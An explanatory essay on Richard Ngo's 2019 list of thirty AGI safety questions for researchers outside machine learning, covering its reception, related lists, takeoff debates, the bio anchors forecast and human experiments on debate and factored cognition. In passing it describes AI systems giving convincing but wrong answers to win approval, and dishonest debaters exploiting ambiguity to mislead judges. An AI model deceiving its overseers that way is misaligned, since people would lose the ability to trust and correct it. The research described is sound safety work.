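# Richard Ngo's "Technical AGI safety research outside AI": thirty questions for researchers beyond machine learning

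## The 2019 list, the reasons behind it and its reception

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including new ones, as people can. In 2019, people working on AGI safety were trying to find out in advance how such systems could go badly wrong and how to prevent it. Much of their work was on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Many of them thought that failing at alignment would pose an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

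Most of these researchers worked on machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell noted in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that safety experiments were often limited to video games, robotics and toy worlds laid out on a grid.

In October of that year Richard Ngo published *Technical AGI safety research outside AI* (2019), a list of 30 questions. He thought answering them would help technical safety work but would probably require expertise from outside AI. Ngo had studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and machine learning at Cambridge, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him in 2022. He was then a research engineer on the AGI safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a job he held from October 2018 to September 2020 according to *Richard Ngo*,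 his directory entry on The Org.

### Thirty questions in four groups

Ngo sorted the questions by purpose. Six are about understanding safety problems, eleven about solving them, seven about forecasting AI, and six, under the heading "Meta", about how the safety community runs itself. An economist looking for a suitable question therefore has to read all four groups. Ngo seldom names a discipline, so readers mostly have to infer which field suits a question from what answering it would require.

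The clearest opening for economists is in the group of questions on understanding safety problems. Some safety researchers fear that AI agents that seek influence will come to dominate the economy, or that people will lose control through the combined effects of many automated systems, with no single system responsible. Ngo asks how plausible these fears are and whether someone could restate them in standard economic terms. One of his examples is the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you and knows more than you to serve your interests, as when shareholders rely on managers. A good restatement would let economists apply models they already have. If no one can find one, the fears may rest on something those models leave out.

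One question in the same group is clearly suited to philosophers. Safety researchers often describe AI systems as agents with goals, and Ngo asks how to make those concepts more specific and more useful. He suggests building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The stance works well for a chess program, since the easiest way to guess its next move is to suppose that it wants to win, but it adds nothing to a prediction about a falling stone. Ngo also asks how agency relates to intelligence and to the ability to generalise across widely different domains.

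Another entry concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A continuous takeoff follows earlier trends and a discontinuous one jumps ahead of them, which would presumably leave less time to notice mistakes. Ngo asks for the most compelling arguments on each side, and in particular how to think about the analogy with human evolution, which seems a question for evolutionary biologists and anthropologists. He later studied something close to it in a doctorate on how far the development of AI resembles the biological and cultural evolution of human intelligence, according to the interview notice *I'm interviewing prolific AI safety researcher Richard Ngo*. The other three entries in the group cover the pressures towards building general systems instead of many narrow ones, the ways narrow AI might destabilise society (cybercrime after mass automation,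 for instance), and the strongest arguments that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence.

The eleven entries on solving safety problems range more widely. Ngo asks, for example, which techniques from the study of animal brains and behaviour would help people to analyse AI systems. These techniques are appealing because a neural network's workings consist of numbers that no engineer wrote by hand, and neuroscientists and animal behaviour researchers have long experience of drawing conclusions about brains that nobody designed, in animals that cannot explain their own behaviour.

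A harder question on the list is about the difference between an AI that helps us better understand what we want and one that changes what we want. Suppose someone talks to an assistant for a year and ends up with different ambitions. Psychologists could measure how easily such shifts happen and whether people notice them. Those measurements would not settle which shifts count as insight and which as manipulation, because that is a philosophical question.

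Ngo also asks which features of our ancestors' environment contributed most to empathy and altruism, what the counterparts of those features are in AI training, and how to strengthen them. Evolutionary psychologists could study the ancestral environment, but someone who understands AI training would have to judge whether the counterparts are real. Two related questions nearby in the list are what makes people in present-day cultures cooperate and how tightly human motivation and intelligence are linked. Ngo suggests brain disorders as a source of evidence on the second.

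The remaining entries in this group include one on the facts about deployed AI that decision-makers need to track and one on collecting huge numbers of human judgements about AI behaviour. Ngo asks how to test debate, in which two AI systems argue before a less capable judge, and factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into small pieces, each solved by someone who sees only that piece. He also asks how to convey goals to an AI without giving it a reason to tamper with the channel that conveys them and, in a single sentence, how to contain and supervise AI systems securely. One entry, "Various questions in decision theory, logical uncertainty and game theory relevant to agent foundations", is a placeholder that names no specific questions. (Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents.) The other 29 entries contain specific questions, and most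 have two or more.

In one of the forecasting questions, Ngo asks about the economics and logistics of building microchips and data centres, and how the supply of computing power would respond to different levels of demand. This is the easiest of the forecasting questions for outsiders to take up, since an industrial economist could start on it without any view about AGI. Cognitive scientists and zoologists could help with another, on how the best AI systems compare with animals and people, and how cognitive ability grows with brain size, learning time and the complexity of the surroundings. For historians, there is a question about how AI is like or unlike the industrial revolution, electricity and nuclear weapons. Ngo also asks about likely routes to AGI and their timing, public and government opinion, the jobs that firms will be keenest to automate, and the lessons of AI's history.

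In the Meta group, Ngo asks how to spread norms of careful testing through machine learning, and what researchers could learn from other engineering disciplines with strict standards, such as aerospace. Historians and sociologists of technology know how such standards came about. He also asks what holds back forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where people post probabilities for future events, and what stops effective prediction markets from existing. Economists have studied such markets. Ngo also wants a map of the biggest disagreements between safety researchers, with the distribution of opinion and the cruxes, meaning the points each disagreement depends on. A survey researcher could measure the distribution, but finding the cruxes takes someone who can follow the arguments. The remaining questions cover growing the field, sharing information within it, and borrowing norms and institutions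 from elsewhere.

Some entries fit the title better than others. Estimating the likely pathways to AGI seems to require considerable expertise in AI, and how best to grow the safety field is at least as much a management question as a research one. The entries on principal-agent problems, chip supply and the origins of altruism are a much better fit, because established disciplines already have relevant methods and data for each.

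### Why look beyond machine learning?

Ngo gives almost no argument for the list. In the introduction to *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, he says that answers would be useful and that people outside AI will probably have to supply them. He calls progress on the first group of questions "particularly vital" and plausibly within reach of researchers from many academic backgrounds. He closes by thanking Beth Barnes and a discussion group at a retreat held by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

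Ngo's later interview with 80,000 Hours suggests why the first group mattered so much to him. He first thought the field's biggest gaps were technical. Then he found much less clarity than he expected about what the problem was and what its central concepts meant, and he worked on clarifying them for a while. If this was already his view in 2019, the priority makes sense, because a field that cannot state its problem clearly will have trouble recognising a solution, and stating the problem clearly doesn't mainly require machine learning experience.

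Irving and Askell, who were both at OpenAI, had published a much fuller argument that February. They start from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as rules. The practical alternative is to ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better, train a model on the answers, and then train the AI system to score well according to that model. If people answered every such question reliably, the only remaining uncertainty would be about the machine learning. Irving and Askell think people do not, for four reasons.

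People have cognitive and ethical biases, and their quick answers tend to reflect snap judgement more than deliberation. They often lack the relevant knowledge. For example, a person may need to know both medicine and law to say whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, require more thinking than anyone can do. Sometimes the right answer also depends on a community's practices. Irving and Askell give the example of a game in which one player hands money to another and trusts that player to return a fair share, which may mean half in one place and something else in another.

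The quality of the finished system therefore depends on facts about people, including which ways of asking a question bring out their better judgement. Irving and Askell expect the difficulty to grow as AI improves. A capable system may give answers that sound right but are wrong in ways that are hard to spot, even without any intent to deceive. If its training rewards whatever people approve of, it may not distinguish what is true from what they approve of.

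Irving and Askell proposed studying the human side without waiting for better machines. In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious argument in ordinary language, so they suggested that people play the AI systems' parts. Researchers in human-computer interaction already used a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the machine, though here the substitution would be open. An experiment on debate, for instance, would have two human debaters and a human judge. It would require people who know how to design experiments on human reasoning, but no machine learning. The relevant fields they list include experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, neuroscience and law.

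Irving and Askell wanted these recruits to study how well untrained people judge arguments, whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, and whether training or teamwork improves it. They took encouragement from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and continued to do so for years. Even brief training improved ordinary forecasters for a year or more. Irving and Askell hoped a similar programme might find or train "superjudges".

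Irving and Askell's main worry was that an experiment could give false reassurance by suggesting that an alignment method works when it does not. Human volunteers may be poor liars, for example, in which case the honest side would win for a reason that would not hold for a machine. They also thought the work might eventually need a very large number of people, perhaps tens of thousands giving millions of short judgements. But they argued that someone designing an oversight scheme can train the judges, drop the bad ones, or give up on whole classes of question, a freedom that social scientists studying people in everyday life rarely have. A negative result would also be valuable, because it would leave time to try another method. In OpenAI's announcement of the article, Irving and Askell wrote that the company was hiring full-time social scientists for the work.

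Part of this case soon became outdated. ChatGPT, released in 2022 a few weeks after 80,000 Hours recorded its interview with Ngo, could answer almost any sort of request in fluent prose. Human stand-ins had been necessary because articulate machines were scarce, and that was changing. The argument about human judgement does not depend on that scarcity, and if anything, better machines make it more pressing.

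Irving and Askell's reasoning supports only part of Ngo's list. The entries on gathering judgements, testing debate and telling help from manipulation follow from it. The entries on the economics of data centres and the lessons of aerospace need a simpler justification, which is that AI will arrive in an economy and a society, and people in other fields have studied these for longer.

### Wei Dai's list for philosophers

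Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in online discussion of alignment, had also written a list for outsiders, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, posted in August 2019. Dai guessed that philosophers stayed away partly because they did not know how many of the open problems were philosophical. His list covers this one discipline in depth. It includes the standard disputes in decision theory, how to share the benefits of AGI fairly, how an AI should combine the preferences of several users, what normativity is (what it means for something to be what one ought to do), and what counts as correct philosophical reasoning.

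One reply welcomed the idea but offered a list "almost entirely disjoint" from Dai's. Its three items were to analyse agency and goal-directed behaviour along Dennett's lines, to set out the arguments that AGI is dangerous as rigorously as possible, and to evaluate the assumption that cognitive work can be broken into parts. Ngo very probably wrote the reply, since all three items reappear in his list two months later and the sentence about intelligence and generalising is the same in both.

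The discussion that followed is the most substantial from the time about anything that ended up on the list. Dai doubted that philosophers had much to do on agency. Dennett's point seemed rather trivial to him if it was only that it sometimes helps to treat a thing as a rational agent. The answer was that Dennett had identified the right question, when the stance is useful, but had left the key details vague. On this view, defining an agent as something that maximises a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes) did not help much, and philosophers were the people best placed to do better. Dai replied that the definition was appealing in theory and useful in practice, and pointed to the whole of economics. Neither persuaded the other, but they agreed on roughly where they disagreed.

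Dai also noted that a rigorous statement of the dangers would include several items from his own list. One of his reasons for expecting AGI to be dangerous was that it would speed up other kinds of intellectual progress more than philosophical progress. The reply's author acknowledged the overlap and explained that the second item referred mainly to the best-known arguments. The two lists therefore overlapped more than they first appeared to, and the main difference was in priorities. Dai wanted philosophers to work on problems that an AI or its designers would eventually have to get right, while the reply's author wanted them to clarify the concepts that safety researchers were already using in their arguments.

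Other readers of Dai's list made criticisms that also apply to Ngo's. One wanted more detail on each point so that newcomers could see the context. Another objected that the list mixed questions on which progress was possible with questions that philosophers had effectively finished with, and warned that people sent to work on the latter would end up frustrated. Ngo's entries are only a sentence or two each, so they also give outsiders little help in telling tractable questions from hopeless ones, although many link to further reading.

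### How readers received it

Readers liked Ngo's list. It appeared on his blog, on the Alignment Forum (a site for alignment researchers) and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Five judges voted on the EA Forum Prize for October 2019, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave the list second place and $500, behind an essay by Gregory Lewis on making decisions with little data. The judge who wrote up the result thought that fields are more likely to thrive when they can offer scholars interesting open problems, and credited Ngo with going a step further by finding problems for people who might not otherwise consider AGI safety. The judge also praised the post's many links and called it a good idea well executed.

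The comments on the EA Forum copy of *Technical AGI safety research outside AI* are brief and mostly approving. Commenters called posts of this type valuable and the list very nice. The most useful comment pointed to earlier lists by Luke Muehlhauser, the research group AI Impacts, Dai, and Kaj Sotala, who had argued for the relevance of psychology and cognitive science. Ngo's idea plainly had predecessors, and he mainly added breadth.

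On the Alignment Forum, one commenter proposed adding systems engineering, the design of large systems whose many parts must work together, which Ngo had left out. The commenter cited an MIT programme on systems that must cope with changes in their environment after they are designed, and a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to speed up the delivery of new vehicles. The DARPA programme seemed relevant to Ngo's question about whether advanced AI might arise from a combination of many narrow services. Few if any comments on the post engaged more closely with an individual question.

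That December, Rohin Shah summarised the list in one sentence in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research, giving the number of questions and the four categories. Shah gave an opinion on most of the items in that issue, but not on this one. The first item in the issue was an annual review of AI safety research for donors, by a writer who uses the name Larks. Larks thought the topics looked good, found many of them similar to work that AI Impacts and the research organisation Ought were already doing, and valued such lists because they open the field to new researchers.

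In April 2020 Michael Aird included the list in a directory of open research questions for effective altruists. He put it under AI policy, strategy and governance, alongside Dai's list, rather than under technical alignment, even though Ngo's title begins with "Technical". The choice is defensible because "technical" describes the research that the answers are meant to support, and most people who could answer the questions would not call their own work technical AI safety.

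Nearly all of this was a response to the idea of having such a list. Hardly anyone disputed an entry, ranked the entries or offered an answer. Brevity may be part of the reason, since a one-line question gives a critic little to dispute, but Dai's entries were just as short and drew an argument from a reader with rival priorities. No such reader responded to Ngo. People outside machine learning later used the list, beginning with Vael Gates, a social scientist who linked to it in September 2021 in an appeal for students.

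## A social scientist's student programme and the question of evolution

In September 2021 Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist at Stanford, published *Seeking social science students / collaborators interested in AI existential risks*. It included a list of research questions that Gates had drawn largely from conversations and earlier lists, with one group attributed to Ngo. Gates thought that openings for social scientists required specialised skills and a lot of independence, and offered little mentoring. OpenAI and Ought had once advertised jobs for people who could run experiments on human subjects, but as far as Gates knew they had stopped.

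About 30 people replied, many of them willing to work without pay or course credit. Gates took on eight for two months, at nine hours a week each, and met each person or group for half an hour a week. Gates chose them mostly for their willingness to work on shortlisted projects, then let the projects change over time. Gates aimed to train people with little research experience, and described the mentoring as volunteer work for the students' benefit, without expecting help in return.

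The study from this period most clearly linked to Ngo is one that Anson Ho published in December 2021 under Gates's supervision. Ho said that Ngo's question about takeoff and human evolution had motivated him. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant-maker, paid for the project, but the eight students were volunteers, so Ho may have had a separate arrangement with Gates. Ho's background was in experimental physics, and he described his experience of biology and AI as limited.

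### Did evolution make a jump?

Most of the evolutionary arguments Ho collected about whether takeoff will be continuous have the same form: evolution had some property, AI development is similar enough to evolution, so AI development will probably have that property too.

The best-known argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, yet humans now dominate the planet. If intelligence explains the difference, and evolution had been favouring intelligence all along because it helps animals survive and reproduce, then a long, steady process of selection produced a sudden leap, and the steady efforts of AI developers might do the same. This is an argument for a discontinuous takeoff, although one sentence in Ho's study has "continuous", evidently by mistake.

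Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, countered that evolution hardly selected for the relevant abilities until late in the human line, because a chimpanzee gains little from inventing tools or passing on knowledge. Progress may have been smooth once that selection began, and it looks like a leap only on a graph that starts hundreds of millions of years earlier. Developers, by contrast, are always trying to make AI more useful, so its usefulness should grow without a comparable leap. Christiano's claim covers only the traits developers are selecting for, and he accepts that others can change extremely fast.

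Ho left the debate open and asked three questions that he thought had to be answered to settle it: when the selection pressures changed, what the evidence for the change is, and how much of humanity's success came from individual intelligence. He had compiled his arguments mainly from online posts and comments, so the study identifies the missing facts but doesn't supply them.

One counterargument to Christiano concerns cumulative culture. A species might build up a lot of individual learning ability, then advance very quickly once its members become good at learning from each other. On this account the human leap was real, and AI could have similar untapped potential. Ho pointed out that other models of cultural evolution imply no leap.

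Ngo had already examined the same dispute in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He split Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, so evolution could have produced the ability earlier if it had been selecting for it. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AI systems. Ngo gave the first claim about a 50% chance and the second about 30%, while warning that both were hard to state precisely. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 15%.

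On the first claim, Ngo considered three explanations for why no other species has anything like human culture. He thought the most likely, at 45%, was that evolution does not directly select for cultural skills in less intelligent animals, because language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and selection acts mainly on individuals. This explanation supports Christiano's view, but Ngo noted that altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives. He gave 40% to the possibility that culture is of little use to an animal that copies badly. If each copy of a skill has a 90% chance of being right, the skill survives about ten rounds of copying on average, and at 95% it survives about twenty. A small gain in accuracy therefore doubles how long the skill survives, which would make the value of culture rise abruptly. He gave the remaining 15%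 to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without other abilities already in place. The last two explanations both favour a fast takeoff.

Ngo doubted the second claim partly because AI researchers had neglected neural networks for years after an influential critique. He also doubted that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it would help chimpanzees. Engineers design most technologies in detail, but an automatic training process does most of the design of a neural network, and its developers understand the result poorly. They could easily miss an important idea or be unable to specify the ability they want, and training might then select for the wrong things, much as evolution did.

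All this moved Ngo only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he also expected that even fully resolving the question would change little in AI safety work, because Christiano's continuous takeoff is itself far faster than anything in mainstream forecasts. He thought it more useful to compare both camps with people who expect only a higher rate of economic growth.

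Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human leap to a cause that AI does not share. Pope points out that the animals of one generation together perform many billions of steps of learning, but what they have learned is lost when they die. Evolution keeps only a slight shift in the mix of inherited traits. Humans overcame this loss by teaching their young, and gained an enormous amount at once. AI training already keeps what is learned, so it has no equivalent loss to overcome. A comment on Pope's post suggested that a fast takeoff could happen another way, if someone got language models to keep learning stably by themselves, as people do when they work through mathematics. Pope's argument weakens the chimpanzee analogy considerably, but it doesn't rule out a leap with a different cause.

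### Brains as a yardstick

Ho also examined attempts to draw numerical estimates from biology. One compares AI systems with animals by counting neurons. A honeybee has about a million, a dog about two billion, a chimpanzee 28 billion and a human 86 billion, and abilities seem to increase roughly with the number of neurons. If the pattern held for machines, the size of a network would give a rough idea of what it could do.

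Elephants are a problem for this measure, because an African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, nearly three times the human number. Perhaps only neurons in the cortex should count, as Ho suggested in a footnote, but a measure that needs adjusting after each counterexample is not much use for prediction. An animal's behaviour in its own habitat may also be a poor guide to what a similar machine could do elsewhere. A network that could control a dog's body as well as a dog's brain does might be superhuman at other tasks.

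The most ambitious use of biology was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Biological Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. She then estimated when developers would be able to afford it. Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. The evolution anchor, which she weighted at 10%, is the total computation performed by animal nervous systems from the earliest animals to modern humans. Ho gives this as about 10^41 arithmetical operations. The lifetime anchor is the computation one human brain performs on the way to adulthood, about 10^24 operations.

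The two anchors differ by a factor of 10^17. According to Ho, the largest training runs of 2021 had already reached about 10^24 operations without producing anything transformative, and Cotra thought the lifetime anchor was probably wrong. Ho treated the evolution anchor as an upper limit because deliberate engineering should need less computation than evolution's blind and wasteful search. One objection is that the figure counts only the computation inside animals. Evolution also needed a rich environment to test them in, and simulating one could add many orders of magnitude.

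Another objection applies to any argument that intelligence must be fairly easy to find because blind evolution found it. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, only the few planets where it did would have anyone to ask the question, so our existence is little evidence about the odds. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, whom Ho follows, answer that this depends on how one reasons about being an observer. One rule gives more weight to hypotheses on which there are more observers like us, and so supports the view that intelligence is easy to find. Complex learning and memory also evolved independently in several lineages on Earth, and this evidence is less affected by the problem.

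Ho listed seven analogies and seven disanalogies between evolution and AI development, and rated his confidence in each classification from 1 to 5. He gave a 4 to both the speed of the human leap, an analogy, and Christiano's point about selection pressures, a disanalogy. He gave only a 1 to the order in which abilities appear. Language came late in human evolution but early in AI, and he could not tell whether that mattered. He was most confident in the disanalogy that AI has sources of rapid growth that evolution lacked, such as easy copying and the ability of AI systems to improve AI.

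Ho sorted the entries in the list by whether they concern the process that searches for an intelligent system, how that system works, or its effects on the world. He concluded that analogies with evolution can show that a scenario is plausible but only weakly support numerical forecasts, and he remained unsure how much weight they deserve against other arguments.

Ho's most useful point may be that whether progress looks continuous depends on what one measures. The efficiency of lighting has improved along a fairly smooth curve, but the efficiency of LEDs alone, measured from their invention, rose sharply. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether its takeoff was continuous.

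### How the biological forecast fared

Cotra forecast that AGI would arrive around the 2050s. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, considers that date no longer plausible. He finds that Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of computing power but underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%.

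Cotra relied mainly on a study of how much less computation newer programs needed to match a 2012 image classifier. The amount needed had halved about every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like this, where researchers had already made the simple improvements. Once the smaller errors are included, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation (computation adjusted for better methods) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model had a median of 2043, and a recalculation with the newer numbers gives 2030.

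Ho was later the lead author of a 2024 study of this quantity. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the study found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates, of about threefold and fourfold a year. The MIRI analysis puts the rate at 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, counting the training that follows the initial run, so even the corrected forecast may be too slow.

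The biology had little to do with the error. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, based on the human brain, barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls this unconvincing. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. The reply argues that a method that accepts such a number deserves distrust even if another bad number happens to offset it. It credits Yudkowsky, who had rejected the whole approach and expected AGI sooner.

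The reply is right that the cancellation was not an achievement. But Yudkowsky had also expected a new paradigm to invalidate the calculation, and the two sides disagree about whether one did. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* attributes much of the recent speed-up to letting models reason for longer before they answer, which Cotra had not modelled. Alexander sees that as a modest change in a mostly predictable trend.

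Davidson's work also suggests that a continuous takeoff need not be slow. In a review of it, *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), Alexander compares progress in AI to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. That would give a government little time to react, even if no single step looked like a jump.

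### Measuring AI that does AI research

Researchers can now directly measure the disanalogy Ho was surest of, that AI can help to improve AI. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research in *TasteVal*. The work has no known link to Ngo's list, but it bears on his takeoff question more directly than evidence about chimpanzees does.

Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The coding agent was the same in every run. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt on each problem set the standard, and a model that matches it in half the chip time scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15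 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

Between 2023 and December 2025 this efficiency doubled every 14 months, and since then it has doubled every three months. Nine months at the new rate makes it about five times as high as the old trend would have. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the chip time used, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace. As in Ho's lighting example, the same experiments can show a sharp break or steady progress, depending on the measure.

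Which measure matters more depends on what limits AI research. Getting the same result in less time is worth a great deal if laboratories are short of computing power for experiments, but less if they are short of new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so these problems may not require invention.

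The problems were also unusually tidy, with a fast and reliable score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. They also did not test whether models can choose problems worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

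Jaffe and Sherburn also put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model. The probability that improving research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It makes the big assumption that results from one chip and tidy problems carry over to the research of a large laboratory. Another year of such measurements could show that the extrapolation is wrong, but new observations of chimpanzees are unlikely to settle the older argument.

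### Where should social scientists go?

Gates came to doubt that AI safety had much room for social scientists as such. In a July 2022 essay, Gates argued that people had read too much into the title of Irving and Askell's article. The jobs it described suited someone with a doctorate in quantitative cognitive science who could program, run large experiments on people and work with machine learning researchers. Gates, who fitted that description, estimated that perhaps zero to two such jobs came up each year. One applicant for a job of this kind at DeepMind said the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research on human subjects.

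Social scientists could also study the field itself, for example by surveying AI researchers, but Gates did not expect this to occupy many more people and had found it surprisingly hard to collect good questions. Gates therefore advised most social scientists who wanted to reduce the risk to consider retraining for technical work, or going into governance, support roles or community building, which was Gates's own preference. Gates thought a few disciplines might be useful without any background in AI, naming mathematics and physics and, less confidently, philosophy and theoretical economics, including work on principal-agent problems. Ho's case fits this, since a physicist had taken up the question about evolution.

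Irving had been more encouraging in a comment on the 2021 call. He had moved to DeepMind, where he was working with social scientists in governance, ethics and psychology, and he offered to answer questions. But he could have such colleagues even if there were very few vacancies. The founders of PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that brings researchers on biological and social systems into AI safety, were keener than Gates to seek out people from other disciplines. Gates leaned towards recruiting mathematicians and theorists directly, but said that more top safety researchers with social science backgrounds would be persuasive evidence for the founders' view.

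Other readers thought Gates had underestimated the need. One who had worked on AI safety projects for the British government found the sociologists on those teams extremely useful. Another thought the field could absorb 5,000 or more social scientists over thirty years. The criticism Gates liked best was that the essay confused the jobs available with the work that needed doing. Gates accepted that the essay was about the near term, partly because it had grown out of a job search.

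Funding has since become available for work outside those vacancies. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving is chief scientist, launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million. Its research agenda includes economic theory, game theory and cognitive science as well as machine learning. An economist with such a grant can work on alignment without leaving an economics department, so a count of specialised jobs like the one Gates made in 2022 would now miss some openings.

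## Testing whether people can judge AI arguments

Ngo asks how to test debate and factored cognition, which calls for the human experiments Irving and Askell had proposed. He also asks how plausible it is that language can divide thinking into separate pieces. A commenter on *Technical AGI safety research outside AI* pointed out that Ought was already studying this through psychological research.

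### How the two methods work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game in which two systems defend different answers to a question, taking turns to make short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, each does better by exposing the other's false claims. The judge must be able to recognise a good refutation, even without knowing the answer. The method also assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

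*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a debate about a long science fiction story that the judge cannot read. In the story, an alien ship is carrying off its passengers, and the judge is asked what the ship's main concern is. One debater answers that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The other answers that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters, and quotes the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The first debater replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship saying that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The judge cannot search the story for bounty hunters, but the second debater can, and has quoted nothing about them.

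Factored cognition, which Ought (2018) set out to explore, would split the same dispute among several people. One person might see only the last quotation and decide whether it shows that the masters want to examine the passengers. Another might see only that conclusion and the two answers, and decide which answer it favours. This works only if each piece is small enough for one person to judge reliably but still includes the context they need.

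Iterated amplification, a training method developed by Christiano, depends on the same assumption. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI system, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new system to imitate what the person and the copies produced together. Copies of the new system help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If some important question cannot be split up in words, the method cannot answer it. Debate needs a weaker version of the assumption, because the debaters pick out one disputed branch of the argument and nobody has to work through the rest.

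### Judging arguments one piece at a time

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge had to say what a music critic thought of an album after reading at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong answer, though neither could fake a quotation. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a different judge decided which expert's reply was honest.

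Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but they mostly didn't. The chains of questions also became unmanageable. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, and never reached an answer. Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably, so it turned to shorter arguments that its own staff had prepared.

The follow-up, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), used 49 claims about film reviews, 24 true and 25 false. An expert supported each claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. At least four people rated each step, and most saw little or nothing of the rest of the argument. A claim passed only if every step did. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when subclaims connected the quotations to the claim. But the researchers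 chose the passing thresholds after seeing the data, and other reasonable thresholds gave between 55% and 67% for the version with subclaims. The experiment did not establish that adding subclaims helped.

We learn more about the assumption from the mistakes than from the averages. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Each step looked sound, and judges didn't notice that nothing connected the excitement to the politics. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, which can't show that a connection is missing.

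### Physics debates and obfuscated arguments

*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate on physics puzzles in late 2019. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Human debaters stood in for AI systems, and the team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. It chose this target over a statistical comparison with another method because it wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage. The early debates missed this target, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them.

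Dishonest debaters avoided questions and exploited ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, its displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but water need not spill. If it includes the air, an increase would make water spill, but its displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to what came later, so its answers can't shift to suit the step now under attack.

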